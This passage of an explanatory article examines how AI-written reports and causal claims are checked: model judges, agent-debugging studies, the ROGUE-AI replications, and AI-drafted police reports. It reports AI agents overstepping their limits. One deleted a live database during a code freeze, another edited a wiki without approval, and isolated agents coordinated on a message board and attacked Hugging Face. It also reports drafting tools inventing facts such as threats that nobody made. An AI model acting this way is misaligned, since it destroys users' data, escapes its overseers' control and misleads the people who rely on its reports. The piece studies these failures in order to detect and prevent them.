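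The 25.0 per cent measures completeness, not the share of citations that were correct, so an agent that reported a single action with perfect citations would also score badly. It counts only citations attached to the attack steps listed in a report. In one investigation, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for all 13 recoverable actions but cited enough for only 10. For one of the other three, a missing record did appear in the report, but in the description of a program instead of the step it helped to prove. Someone checking that step from its own citations would still have found a gap.

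The averages also hide large differences between models. With all logs available, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80.3 per cent of the recoverable actions, compared with 59.0 per cent for MiniMax-M3. The searches that came with the alerts returned enough evidence for only 16.4 per cent.

Two sets of reports can have almost the same score even when different statements are supported in each. When the researchers removed the network logs, the share of actions with enough citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points among actions that were recoverable both with and without those logs. But 35.5 per cent of the actions that had enough citations in the first reports no longer did, and newly supported actions offset most of that loss. Some of this change may be ordinary variation, because each comparison involves two separate runs of an agent.

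### How far to trust a model judge

People can't check every statement in thousands of reports at two and a half minutes each. Model judges are much faster. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, describes a test by Croxford and colleagues in which a model graded a clinical summary in 22 seconds, while doctors took about ten minutes. The model's grades were also close to the doctors'.

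Chung and colleagues compared VeriFact with the majority verdict of three clinicians. When all three disagreed, two more clinicians looked at the statement, and if those two also disagreed, a group discussion settled it. These are the results for AI-written summaries, using VeriFact's best settings:

| | Whole sentences | Atomic claims |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact and the clinicians' final verdict | 92.7% | 88.8% |
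| One clinician and another | 84.7% | 88.5% |

They later revised the data, and *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a final set of 13,070 statements. Agreement reached 93.2 per cent in the published version of the study, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

The researchers suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. The comparison doesn't show that, because a majority verdict cancels out some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than a single clinician. Suppose there were only two possible verdicts, and each clinician independently gave the right one with probability *p*. Two clinicians would then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Their 88.5 per cent agreement on atomic claims would imply that *p* is about 94 per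 cent, higher than VeriFact's 88.8 per cent. For whole sentences, the same calculation gives about 92 per cent, close to VeriFact's result. These figures are rough, because real clinicians' mistakes aren't independent, but "about as good as a clinician" seems a fairer description.

High overall agreement can also come mostly from easy statements. Clinicians usually agreed when a statement was supported, but agreement was only 31 to 34 per cent for statements in the AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as not supported. Selecting statements this way guarantees some disagreement, but the human verdicts are still least certain for statements that may be unsupported, which are the ones a reviewer most needs help with.

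VeriFact also made errors with the same verdicts, often returning "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". With one of its best settings, it never returned "not addressed" for a sentence from an AI-written summary. On summaries written by doctors, which contained more information from outside the available record, merging the two negative verdicts raised agreement by 10 to 15 points, to about 79 per cent. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact's judge to do worse if people edit an AI draft and add what they know. An engineer who corrects a draft from memory could therefore get more warnings even if the corrections make it more accurate.

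Other model judges have given grades that were too high. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reviews two studies in which models and people graded medical guidelines. On average, the models' grades were higher than people's by 12.5 points in one study and by 22 to 60 points, depending on the criterion, in the other. A model's own knowledge can also interfere with its grading. For example, GPT-4o marked a faithful summary as wrong because the medical advice in it was dangerous.

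In Kamelhar's tests, the choice of judge changed the outcome considerably. He had a model write 200 summaries with deliberate mistakes. The system accepted 135 of them with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 24 with Claude Opus 4.7 in a run with the same instructions. In a separate test on 1,000 single claims, four judges labelled only 31 to 37 per cent of the contradicted claims as contradicted. They labelled many of the others as ungrounded, so they had detected a problem but not that the evidence showed the opposite.

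Kamelhar also had Opus 4.7 grade 50 of the flawed summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged. The correlation between Opus's grades and the GSAR scores was −0.24, though with so few summaries the true correlation could be zero. A higher score therefore didn't mean a better summary. One reason was that GPT-5.4 gave credit for statements that something wasn't in the evidence, even when the same summary contained invented details. In four other runs, a login problem cut off the judge, and the software silently replaced it with a set of simple rules. The results looked normal until Kamelhar inspected the individual verdicts.

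### Measuring the judge's errors

An organisation can measure how often its judge is wrong by having people label a random sample of statements. The labellers should work from the records without seeing the judge's verdicts first, since those could influence them. At least two people should label each statement, because their disagreements show how clear the verdicts are.

Here is an invented result for 200 statements, with "unsupported" and "contradicted" merged into one group:

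| | People: supported | People: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 152 | 16 |
| Judge: not supported | 8 | 24 |

The judge agreed with people on 176 of the 200 statements, or 88 per cent, but a judge that approved every statement would have reached 80 per cent. The judge caught only 24 of the 40 bad statements, a *detection rate* of 60 per cent. It also flagged 8 of the 160 good ones, a *false-alarm rate* of 5 per cent.

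With these two rates, the organisation can correct the judge's figures for other reports. The estimated share of bad statements is (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*), where *f* is the share of statements the judge flags, *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 14 per cent of the statements in next month's reports, the estimate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 16 per cent.

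The estimate is rough because the detection rate comes from only 40 bad statements. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 45 to 74 per cent, and this uncertainty alone means the share of bad statements could be anywhere from 13 to 23 per cent.

Labelling only the statements that the judge flagged takes less work and would show that 24 of its 32 warnings were justified, but it would miss the 16 bad statements that the judge approved.

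The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the new reports as on the sample. A judge tested on short outages may do worse on break-ins, where the evidence for one statement is often spread over several records. The judge's behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model, so the organisation needs to label a new sample after each update.

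## How is the claim about the cause tested?

The log contradicts the AI's claim that release 212 caused the payment time-outs, but it doesn't establish that the lower connection limit caused them. Investigators can test a causal claim in five ways. The table lists these tests roughly from weakest to strongest and applies them to both explanations.

| Test | Release 212 | Lower connection limit |
|---|---|---|
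| Did the cause come before the effect? | No, the time-outs began three minutes earlier | Yes, by two minutes |
| Does the record show a path from one to the other? | No | Only the two ends of it |
| Without the cause, would the effect have been absent? | No, the time-outs outlasted the rollback | Probably, since they ended two minutes after the limit went back up |
| Do rival explanations fit worse? | No, the connection limit fits better | Not all of them: an overloaded database fits too |
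| Does the effect return when someone restores the cause? | Nobody tried | Nobody tried |

Timing is mostly useful for ruling causes out, because many harmless things also happened before 14:03. Even then, the times need checking, because the entry at 14:06 might record the end of a deployment, and some servers could then have been running release 212 a few minutes earlier. The restart times of the individual servers would show whether they were.

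The log lacks the middle steps of the propagation path from the connection limit to the time-outs. Databases usually count their open connections, so these steps may be recorded in another file. Even a complete path wouldn't prove that the limit caused most of the time-outs, since a few requests might have waited for a connection while most timed out for another reason.

### Why-Because Analysis

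Why-Because Analysis, a method for investigating accidents, is built around the third test. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, developed it with colleagues in the 1990s, initially for aircraft accidents. The investigator asks why the accident happened, draws each answer as a box with an arrow to the thing it explains, and then asks why about each new box. An arrow stays in the diagram only if it passes the *counterfactual test*, which requires that the second thing wouldn't have happened if the first hadn't. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed imagining a world as similar as possible to the real one except that the supposed cause is missing. The investigator also checks whether all the causes leading into a box are together enough to produce what it describes.

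In the outage, the investigator imagines the same afternoon without release 212. The time-outs had already begun when it went out, and they continued for nine minutes after the rollback, so the outage would have happened anyway. (The release might have made it worse for a while. The log doesn't count the time-outs, so nobody can tell.)

The connection limit probably passes, but the further check shows that a limit of 20 isn't enough to cause time-outs by itself, since 20 connections might be plenty when few payments are coming in, such as at 4 a.m. The diagram needs another box for the claim that the afternoon's payments needed more than 20 connections at once, and someone has to find evidence for that claim.

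Standing conditions, the background facts that an outcome depends on, also pass the counterfactual test. The time-outs wouldn't have happened if the shop had had no customers that afternoon, or if payments didn't need a database. The test gives no way to rank these conditions against the change at 14:01. People usually call the departure from normal "the cause" and treat everything else as background, which is sensible but can hide the most useful finding. If any engineer at the shop can change the limit without approval, that may have been true for years, but it could still be the problem most worth fixing.

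Two causes that are each sufficient create the opposite problem. Suppose a firewall rule had also blocked the card processor at 14:01. Without either the rule or the lower connection limit, the other would still have made payments time out, so neither passes the test, although together they explain the whole outage. The investigator can solve this by imagining both removed at once, or by describing the effect more exactly. Timing out while waiting for a database connection and timing out while waiting for the card processor are different effects, each with its own cause. Engineers can run into the same problem during an outage. In this example, raising the limit wouldn't have ended the time-outs, so they might have dismissed a real cause.

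### What a controlled repeat would add

The strongest rival to the connection limit is still an overloaded database that an engineer was trying to protect.

If the engineer's decision to raise the limit had nothing to do with the load, the timing seems to count against the time-outs having ended by themselves. Had they been equally likely to do so in any minute of the hour after 14:22, the chance of their ending within two minutes would have been 2 in 60, or about 3 per cent. But if the engineer raised the limit because the load had fallen, the time-outs would naturally have ended close to the time of the change.

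The two explanations predict different things outside the log. If the limit caused the incident, open connections should have stayed at 20 while the database had spare capacity. If an overload caused it, the database should have been busy before 14:01.

The engineers could also rebuild the afternoon on a test copy of the shop, replay the recorded payments, and set the limit and the release separately:

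| | Previous release | Release 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 | Normal operation | Tests the release alone |
| Limit of 20 | Tests the limit alone | Tests both together |

Investigators should run each combination several times. Suppose the time-outs appear in all five runs with a limit of 20 and in none of the five with a limit of 100. If the limit made no difference, all five bad runs would be ones with the limit of 20 by chance once in 252 times. With three runs at each limit, the same kind of split would happen by chance once in 20 times.

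The same runs would help find the cause of the memory alarm, which the log doesn't show. The alarm came three minutes after the release and eight minutes after the change to the limit, and no entry records whether it cleared after the rollback. If it sounds with release 212 at both limits, the release is the likely cause. The release may have a leak, in which case memory use would keep growing under a steady load, or it may just need more memory than the old one. If the alarm sounds with both releases at a limit of 20, a backlog of waiting payments is the more likely cause. The alarm might also occur only when release 212 runs at a limit of 20.

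### Judging a cause by whether the fix held

During an incident, engineers usually ship a fix and watch what happens. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) used the results of such fixes to judge an AI agent's diagnoses. He worked at a large technology company that sends marketing messages, and he directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through eight database incidents in ten days. He then reviewed the transcripts and the history of code changes. He counted a hypothesis or fix as a false start if the agent later withdrew it or a later code change corrected it.

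Five of the eight incidents began with a false start. They were the five that depended on many processes using the database at the same time. Here are four of the eight:

| Incident | First idea | What happened next | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs ran out of memory | Give them more memory | The crashes stopped | A program was still loading a whole audience into memory at once |
| A summary couldn't be saved | Save the status earlier | The failure continued, 12 times in six minutes | The program was waiting for a database lock that it held itself |
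| Messages went out slowly | The checks before each message were slow | Measurements ruled this out, and five more ideas failed | A setting capped the number of retries per cycle |
| Updates to the message queue failed | A fault from September | It was real but unrelated | Another process had deleted the rows first |

(A lock stops two processes from changing the same data at once.)

A fix that holds is weak evidence for a diagnosis. In the memory incident, the extra memory ended the crashes without fixing the underlying cause, and the next failure then became visible. A fix can also fail even when the diagnosis is nearly right. The summary problem did involve a lock, but saving earlier didn't release it in time. Changes in load can also mislead, because this system sent most heavily between 9 a.m. and noon, so a useless change that went live at noon could have looked like a cure.

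Pinto also asked whether the agent had made up its wrong hypotheses. He called a hypothesis a fabrication if it asserted something that contradicted evidence the agent had already seen, and *evidence-consistent* if it agreed with everything the agent had seen. None of the wrong hypotheses was a fabrication by this definition.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition of fabrication leaves out unsupported claims. The claim "Release 212 had a memory leak" doesn't conflict with anything in the payment log, so it would count as evidence-consistent even if the model had invented it. Only the claim that the leak caused the time-outs would count as a fabrication.

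In all five incidents with a false start, the agent lacked access to information it needed. One incident involved a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for a lock that the other holds. The database's report listed all the processes involved, but the application's log cut the report off partway. The full text was on the database server, where the agent couldn't read it, so it couldn't identify the other process, however well it reasoned.

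Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did, but in four of the five incidents the agent also made a reasoning error. The cap on retries was in a settings file that the agent could have opened at any time. Pinto coded the incidents alone, after directing the agent himself, and had no comparison in which the same agent had full access. About 79 per cent of the model calls went to an open DeepSeek model and 17 per cent to Claude Opus, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

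### Correcting one step of a transcript

When an AI agent gives a wrong answer, investigators can look in its transcript for the step that led to it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the result right. The word "earliest" is necessary because correcting the last step, where the agent states its answer, always fixes the result. In one example, an agent mixed up three regions labelled X, Y and Z in its first step and passed the mistake to a calculation, which returned a wrong answer.

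The definition is counterfactual, but the team didn't re-run the agents to test what would have happened. The answer key is instead based on the judgement of ten annotators with graduate-level training, who read the transcripts and chose the responsible step with the help of suggestions from language models. They initially agreed on the step 77.9 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

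Models did much worse at finding the same steps. The best of 13, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step in 41.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.7 per cent for random guessing. On mistakes in the use of tools, the five commercial models averaged 11.6 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3 per cent on transcripts of up to five steps to 23.9 per cent on those with eleven or more. That is a bad sign for real investigations, where transcripts can run to hundreds of steps. These models are about a year old, though, and the test contains few easy cases because the team removed every transcript on which four model judges fully agreed.

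In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested causes by re-running the agent. They gave it 346 questions about proteins, and it failed on 141. For each failure, a second agent checked the claims in the transcript against scientific literature and web pages and listed those that several independent sources refuted. A third agent replaced one or more of these claims with corrections. The original agent then continued from the corrected step, with all earlier steps unchanged. If the final answer changed from wrong to right, as it did for 65 of the 141 failures (46 per cent), the researchers counted the corrected claims as the root cause.

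The third agent can correct several claims together, so the method can handle two errors that are each enough to make the answer wrong. But a group of claims whose correction fixes the answer may include some that made no difference.

A bigger weakness is that the rule for naming a root cause requires only one changed answer. Agents vary from run to run, so some failures would disappear on a second try without any correction. Suppose the agent has a 20 per cent chance of getting a question right on any re-run, and the corrections do nothing. After five attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The rule doesn't require re-running the uncorrected transcript, which would show how often failures disappear without a correction.

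### Re-running reported incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, turns a published report of harm by an AI agent into a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in the environment, an action by the agent, and the resulting harm. In their main example, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site.

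From such a report, AI agents build two offline versions of the situation. In the Replit case, both contain the same task, the same code freeze and the same broken search function. In one, the program's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the other, called the *matched control*, the tests use a temporary database. Models then attempt the task several times in each version. If *H* is the hazard and *h* the harm, its effect is

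*τ* = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

where "do" means that the experimenters put the hazard in or took it out themselves. A program decides whether harm occurred by inspecting the files and data at the end. Other checks confirm that a reckless agent can cause the harm with the hazard present but not in the control, and a model from another company reviews each build.

The team collected 253 reports and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. In seven replications, however, the control differed from the original in other ways besides the hazard, which may explain part of the difference there.

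Wang and colleagues also say that they reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of replications. A single harmful session is enough to count, and the total combines quite different results:

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Current models caused harm, clearly more often than in the control | 32 |
| Current models caused harm, but the difference could be chance | 23 |
| Current models caused harm, but there was no finished control | 2 |
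| Only older or weaker models caused harm | 23 |
| Harm occurred in later rounds, after further changes to the replication or the models | 16 |
| No harm in any round | 12 |

In the main runs, current models reproduced 57 of the 108 incidents (53 per cent), and the results gave statistically clear support to the report in only 32 (30 per cent). For the incidents that weren't reproduced, the team kept making changes consistent with the report until harm occurred or there were no more such changes to try. Some replications needed more time, and others needed a product detail that the report had left out. A search that stops at the first success is bound to find more successes than a fixed number of runs. The controls received the same changes, which makes the later results more credible, but the 89 per cent figure is still not the share of reports that the experiment confirmed.

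ROGUE-AI also looks for causes within single sessions. The team took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. Then they made one edit, such as removing time pressure from the task or adding a warning about the hazard, and had the model choose five more times. They also tried a neutral note of the same length, because any extra text might change what a model does.

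An edit identifies a cause only if the confidence intervals with and without the edit don't overlap. With five choices on each side, this requires a drop from five harmful choices to none. At least one edit achieved this in 118 sessions, and two or more did in 62 of those. Naming a single cause in those 62 would be arbitrary, since removing any one of several things would have prevented the harm.

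In another 42 sessions, the model took the harmful step at least four times out of five, and no edit made enough difference. Some of these sessions may have had two causes that were each sufficient, which changing one thing at a time can't reveal.

### The lost television season

Before rebuilding an incident, ROGUE-AI checks the report against a more detailed source. Two reports failed this check. One was about the Swedish version of the reality show *The Challenge*, which lost its finished season weeks before the premiere in November 2026.

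The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server and that the agent had deleted everything. The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown, but other outlets repeated the AI story in their headlines, including TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Even TV4's newsroom picked up the story, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

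According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel TV4 first said it knew nothing about any involvement of AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently and pointed to Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its inquiry had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

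Wang and colleagues therefore left the case out of their replications. That was reasonable, but it doesn't settle what happened. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4, which commissioned the show, has kept the details of its inquiry private. The ROGUE-AI paper cites that article for the inquiry's result, so the check relied on a second-hand summary. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that Lindqvist blamed human factors but did not completely rule out AI involvement.

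The two explanations, "human error" and "an AI agent deleted it", may both be true. Suppose somebody at Mastiff gave an agent permission to delete files on the server, and the agent deleted the season. The season would have survived if the person had not given permission or the agent had not run the command. A working backup would also have prevented the loss. The disagreement would then be about which necessary cause to emphasize. A server log showing which account deleted the files would be better evidence than any of the public statements.

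### From "it can" to "it did"

A successful re-run shows that a cause can produce an outcome. If the rebuilt situation is close enough to the real one, the re-run can also be evidence about what caused the original incident. In one ROGUE-AI replication, GPT-5.6-luna edited a wiki without approval in 12 of 30 repeated sessions with the hazard (40 per cent) and in none of 60 without it. Allowing for chance, the true rate without the hazard could still be as high as about 6 per cent. In that case, of the 40 harmful sessions expected in every 100 with the hazard, at most 6 would have been harmful anyway, so the hazard would have been necessary in at least 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent.

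It is harder to tell whether a rebuilt incident matches the situation in which the real one happened. Reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions or the earlier conversation, so ROGUE-AI fills the gaps with neutral defaults. The team had another model rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions. For only 6 of the 11, both versions had the same result on whether the incident happened again. Each version had only about three sessions with the hazard, so chance may explain some of the disagreement, but the builder's guesses about missing details probably contribute too.

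Sometimes investigators can reproduce only part of the chain of events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated on a message board, and some of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues tested only how the coordination started. They put 70 agents on a closed network and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents asked for help on it. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted anything. This supports the claim that listing the board was enough to start the coordination, but the experiment didn't test how the agents later got out.

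Failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence against a report. An agent that makes a certain mistake in 10 per cent of runs has a 73 per cent chance of not making it in three runs, and a 21 per cent chance of not making it in 15. The result also depends on which model is tested. According to the paper, the five models wiped the Replit database in about half of the sessions overall, but GPT-5.6-luna didn't do it once in 66. A test with that model alone would have cast doubt on an incident that Replit's chief executive had confirmed.

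Software without a language model usually behaves more consistently, so a repeat of the payment outage should be easier to interpret. Five consistent runs would show that a limit of 20 produces time-outs under that afternoon's payments. The engineers would still need the database's measurements from 14:03 to show that the limit caused the time-outs then. If nobody kept those measurements, the report should say that the lower limit *probably* caused the outage.

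## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

An engineer could run all of these tests on the payment outage in an afternoon. Most AI drafts get much less checking. One person reads the text, changes a few things and signs it. Police reports are useful for studying how well this works, because many US police departments now use software that drafts reports from body camera audio, and reviewers can compare the report with the recording afterwards.

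### From the body camera to the signature

Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes the usual process. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The camera records sound and video | The officer sees something but doesn't mention it aloud |
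| Transcript | Speech recognition turns the sound into text | The text has wrong words or the wrong speaker, or includes a television in the background |
| Draft | The officer enters the type of incident, its severity and whether there was an arrest, and a language model writes the narrative | The model adds, drops or misreads something |
| Editing | The officer fills gaps, corrects the draft and signs it | The officer misses an error |
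| Approval | A supervisor reads the report | The supervisor wasn't there and may not watch the recording |

Axon says in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that Draft One works strictly from the transcript. It does not use the video. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, reports that the deputy police chief of Anchorage, Alaska, where police tried the tool, told reporters that the tool has no access to what an officer saw but didn't say. Draft One leaves bracketed placeholders for officers to fill in, but these can only mark gaps that show up in the transcript.

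Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, therefore trained officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing. This gives the software more material, but a mistaken remark at the scene can appear in the report as an established fact.

The transcript has errors of its own. The ACLU (2024), a US civil liberties organisation, points out that speech recognition does much worse on Black English than on standard English, and warns that a language model may compound the mistakes. A garbled line in a transcript is visibly wrong, but once a model has turned it into a smooth sentence, the officer has no reason to suspect it.

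### The frog and the threats

In Heber City, Utah, Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software had treated its dialogue as part of the incident. The officer who edited the draft caught the error before submitting the report, according to Sims in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog*.

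An Australian draft contained a much more believable mistake. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites an October 2026 report by Australia's ABC News about a case involving a hidden firearm. Draft One wrote that the person with the gun had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman said in it that there had been "no threats or anything like that". The police noticed the mistake because they were testing the tool on a past case.

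Two faults could have produced this sentence. The transcript may have lost the word "no", or the model may have added a threat because stories about a frightened woman and a gun often include one. Comparing the draft with the transcript would show which. But in either case, the officer who has to sign the report would have trouble spotting the error, because nothing in the sentence looks wrong.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, wrote in a September 2024 memo that a draft by Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* quotes the memo. The office stopped accepting police narratives written with the help of AI.

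| Error | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| An officer turns into a frog | Common sense |
| An absent officer appears at the scene | Knowledge of who was there |
| A woman reports threats that she denied | The recording, or a clear memory of the conversation |
| The draft omits something the officer saw but didn't mention | The officer's memory, or the video |

An officer's memory is not fully independent of the draft, because what people read or hear about an event afterwards can change what they remember of it. ACLU of Missouri's *AI generated police reports raise concerns around transparency, bias* therefore argues that officers should record their own recollections before they see an AI version. If an officer reads about threats in the draft and then tries to remember whether the woman mentioned any, his memory is no longer a separate source to check the draft against.

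### What supervisors notice

In a blind experiment, police supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. Adams and other researchers showed 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above, who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. Draft One had helped to write 20 of the 80, according to the ACLU. The reviewers gave 354 ratings in all. Their results contradict advice from Police1, a trade website for police, that supervisors can spot AI writing by its style.

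They still rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. This is consistent with the coin-flip result because the ratings for the two kinds of report overlapped heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who took one report of each kind and guessed that the one rated less accurate was the AI-assisted one would be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

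The evidence for the difference is fairly weak. A gap in accuracy ratings this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.038), but the researchers compared six ratings. If the six were unrelated and AI made no difference, at least one would show a gap that unlikely in about 21 per cent of experiments (1 − 0.962⁶). The AI-assisted reports did worse on all six, but the same people gave all the ratings, and a reader who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several of them. The overall quality score showed no reliable difference.

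The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the recording. A supervisor might mark down a correct report because it reads oddly, but would probably have accepted the Australian sentence about threats.

The ACLU takes the result as a sign that AI polish doesn't fool experienced managers. That seems too generous, since the managers approved the same share of both kinds of report, about 22 per cent. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from software with no visual input, but didn't reject more of them. The low approval rate shows that these managers were strict, but not that they were strict about the right things.

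### Trusting the machine

The officer who was at the scene has a better chance than a supervisor of catching errors, but may stop looking for them. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and miss what it leaves out.

The classic experiment is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task that included watching instruments and responding to certain events. Some students had a computer aid that announced the events and was right nearly all the time. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded to it 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. The instruments were accurate and visible to everyone, so students with the aid who missed an event had the information they needed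 to catch it. Some also followed the aid's advice when the instruments contradicted it.

The participants were students using a simulator in the 1990s, and watching a gauge is different from reading a report. Still, both mistakes have clear counterparts in reviewing a police draft. An officer may not notice that the draft leaves out the knife on the table, or may accept its claim of a threat that nobody made.

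Experience can make reviewers less careful. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warns that officers who check their first few drafts carefully may stop after dozens of good ones. If one draft in 20 contained a serious error, 36 per cent of officers would see none in their first 20 drafts (0.95²⁰), even if they checked every line, and their own experience would give them good reason to check less carefully.

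### Planted errors

Axon tries to address this problem by deliberately putting mistakes into the drafts. In a trial by the Phoenix police from October to December 2026, every draft contains an error that the officer has to find before signing, according to City Councilwoman Ann O'Brien in ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a planted error in Warren, Michigan, that involved a "time loop". Officers there also have to write at least 10 per cent of the report themselves.

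A reviewer who rejects a planted absurdity, such as a time loop, must have looked at the page but may not have compared it with the recording, because the error is obvious without it.

Departments could also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a review has missed, as software testers have long done. Suppose a department plants 50 errors in a month's drafts, and officers correct 30 of them along with 12 real errors. The officers have caught 60 per cent of the planted errors. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, the drafts contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 of them, and about 8 remain.

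Now suppose the planted errors are all obvious ones, such as frogs and time loops, and the officers remove all 50. The same calculation gives 12 / 1 = 12 real errors with none remaining, although 8 real errors are still in the reports. The estimate is wrong because the planted errors were easier to catch than the real ones.

Planted errors would be more useful if they were plausible, such as the wrong street or a threat that nobody made. Such an error would do harm if it stayed in a report, but the software has a list of what it planted and could block the report until the officer removes it. Departments would also need to record how often officers miss these errors at the first attempt. Phoenix's list of planned measures includes overtime, response times and the time officers spend on reports, but not errors.

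### The time that checking takes

Vendors sell these tools mainly as a way to save time. The makers of Draft One and Truleo, a similar product, have claimed savings of 80 to 90 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Axon advertises a figure of 82 per cent from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, which Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* traces to officers' own estimates. Officers in Heber City say AI cuts their writing time by more than half. One of them says Code Four, a rival tool that also uses the video, saves him six to eight hours a week.

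Adams and colleagues tested the claim that Draft One saves officers time in a 2024 study in Manchester. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the AI tool and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. The officers with AI were not measurably faster. A few reports that took extremely long distort the plain average, but on a logarithmic scale, which limits their influence, reports took about 2 per cent less time with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 20 per cent less to 20 per cent more. An analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant difference between the officers' times before and after the change.

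This rules out anything close to an 82 per cent cut in the time for a whole report, but not a large saving on the narrative alone. Officers also have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, which Draft One doesn't do for them. Many officers already had templates for common incidents.

The trial didn't measure accuracy or how long officers spent correcting drafts. If an officer saved ten minutes on writing and spent them checking the draft, the results would show no time saved, even though the report might be much better.

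Other departments were also disappointed. Anchorage found that the tool saved no time, and Techdirt, a technology blog, reports that both Anchorage and Manchester dropped it. In Lafayette, officers who tested Form One, an Axon product that fills in forms, complained that it got names and number plates wrong. One officer said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the corrections.

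A British evaluation found a longer delay of 18.5 minutes per incident, according to the ACLU, when police in Hertfordshire used AI to turn recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* adds that the statements were harder to read than those written by officers and contained invented material. The evaluation covered the tool's first version, so later versions may do better.

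Thorough checking would use up much of any time saved. Before the trial, a report in Manchester took about 55 minutes on average. An officer who watches a 30-minute recording to check the draft spends more than half that time on the recording.

### Software that watches the video

Police forces can't watch most of what they record. In a year-long London trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video, and officers said prosecutors and investigators often couldn't view it. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, cite these figures to explain why they tested whether AI could do some of the viewing.

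The study used 27 published body-camera recordings from British police, 118 minutes in all. Four AI systems had to transcribe the speech, label each speaker as an officer or a member of the public, and list events such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, with start and end times. An AI model then compared each reported event with the recording.

| System | Words wrong in the transcript | Utterances not matched to the right kind of speaker | Events the recording didn't support |
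|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own combination of models | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

The second column of figures is the most worrying. The best system got about 94 per cent of the words right but failed to match more than a quarter of the utterances to the right kind of speaker, including some utterances it missed altogether. The transcript would look nearly perfect to a reader, but it might attribute a bystander's threat to the suspect.

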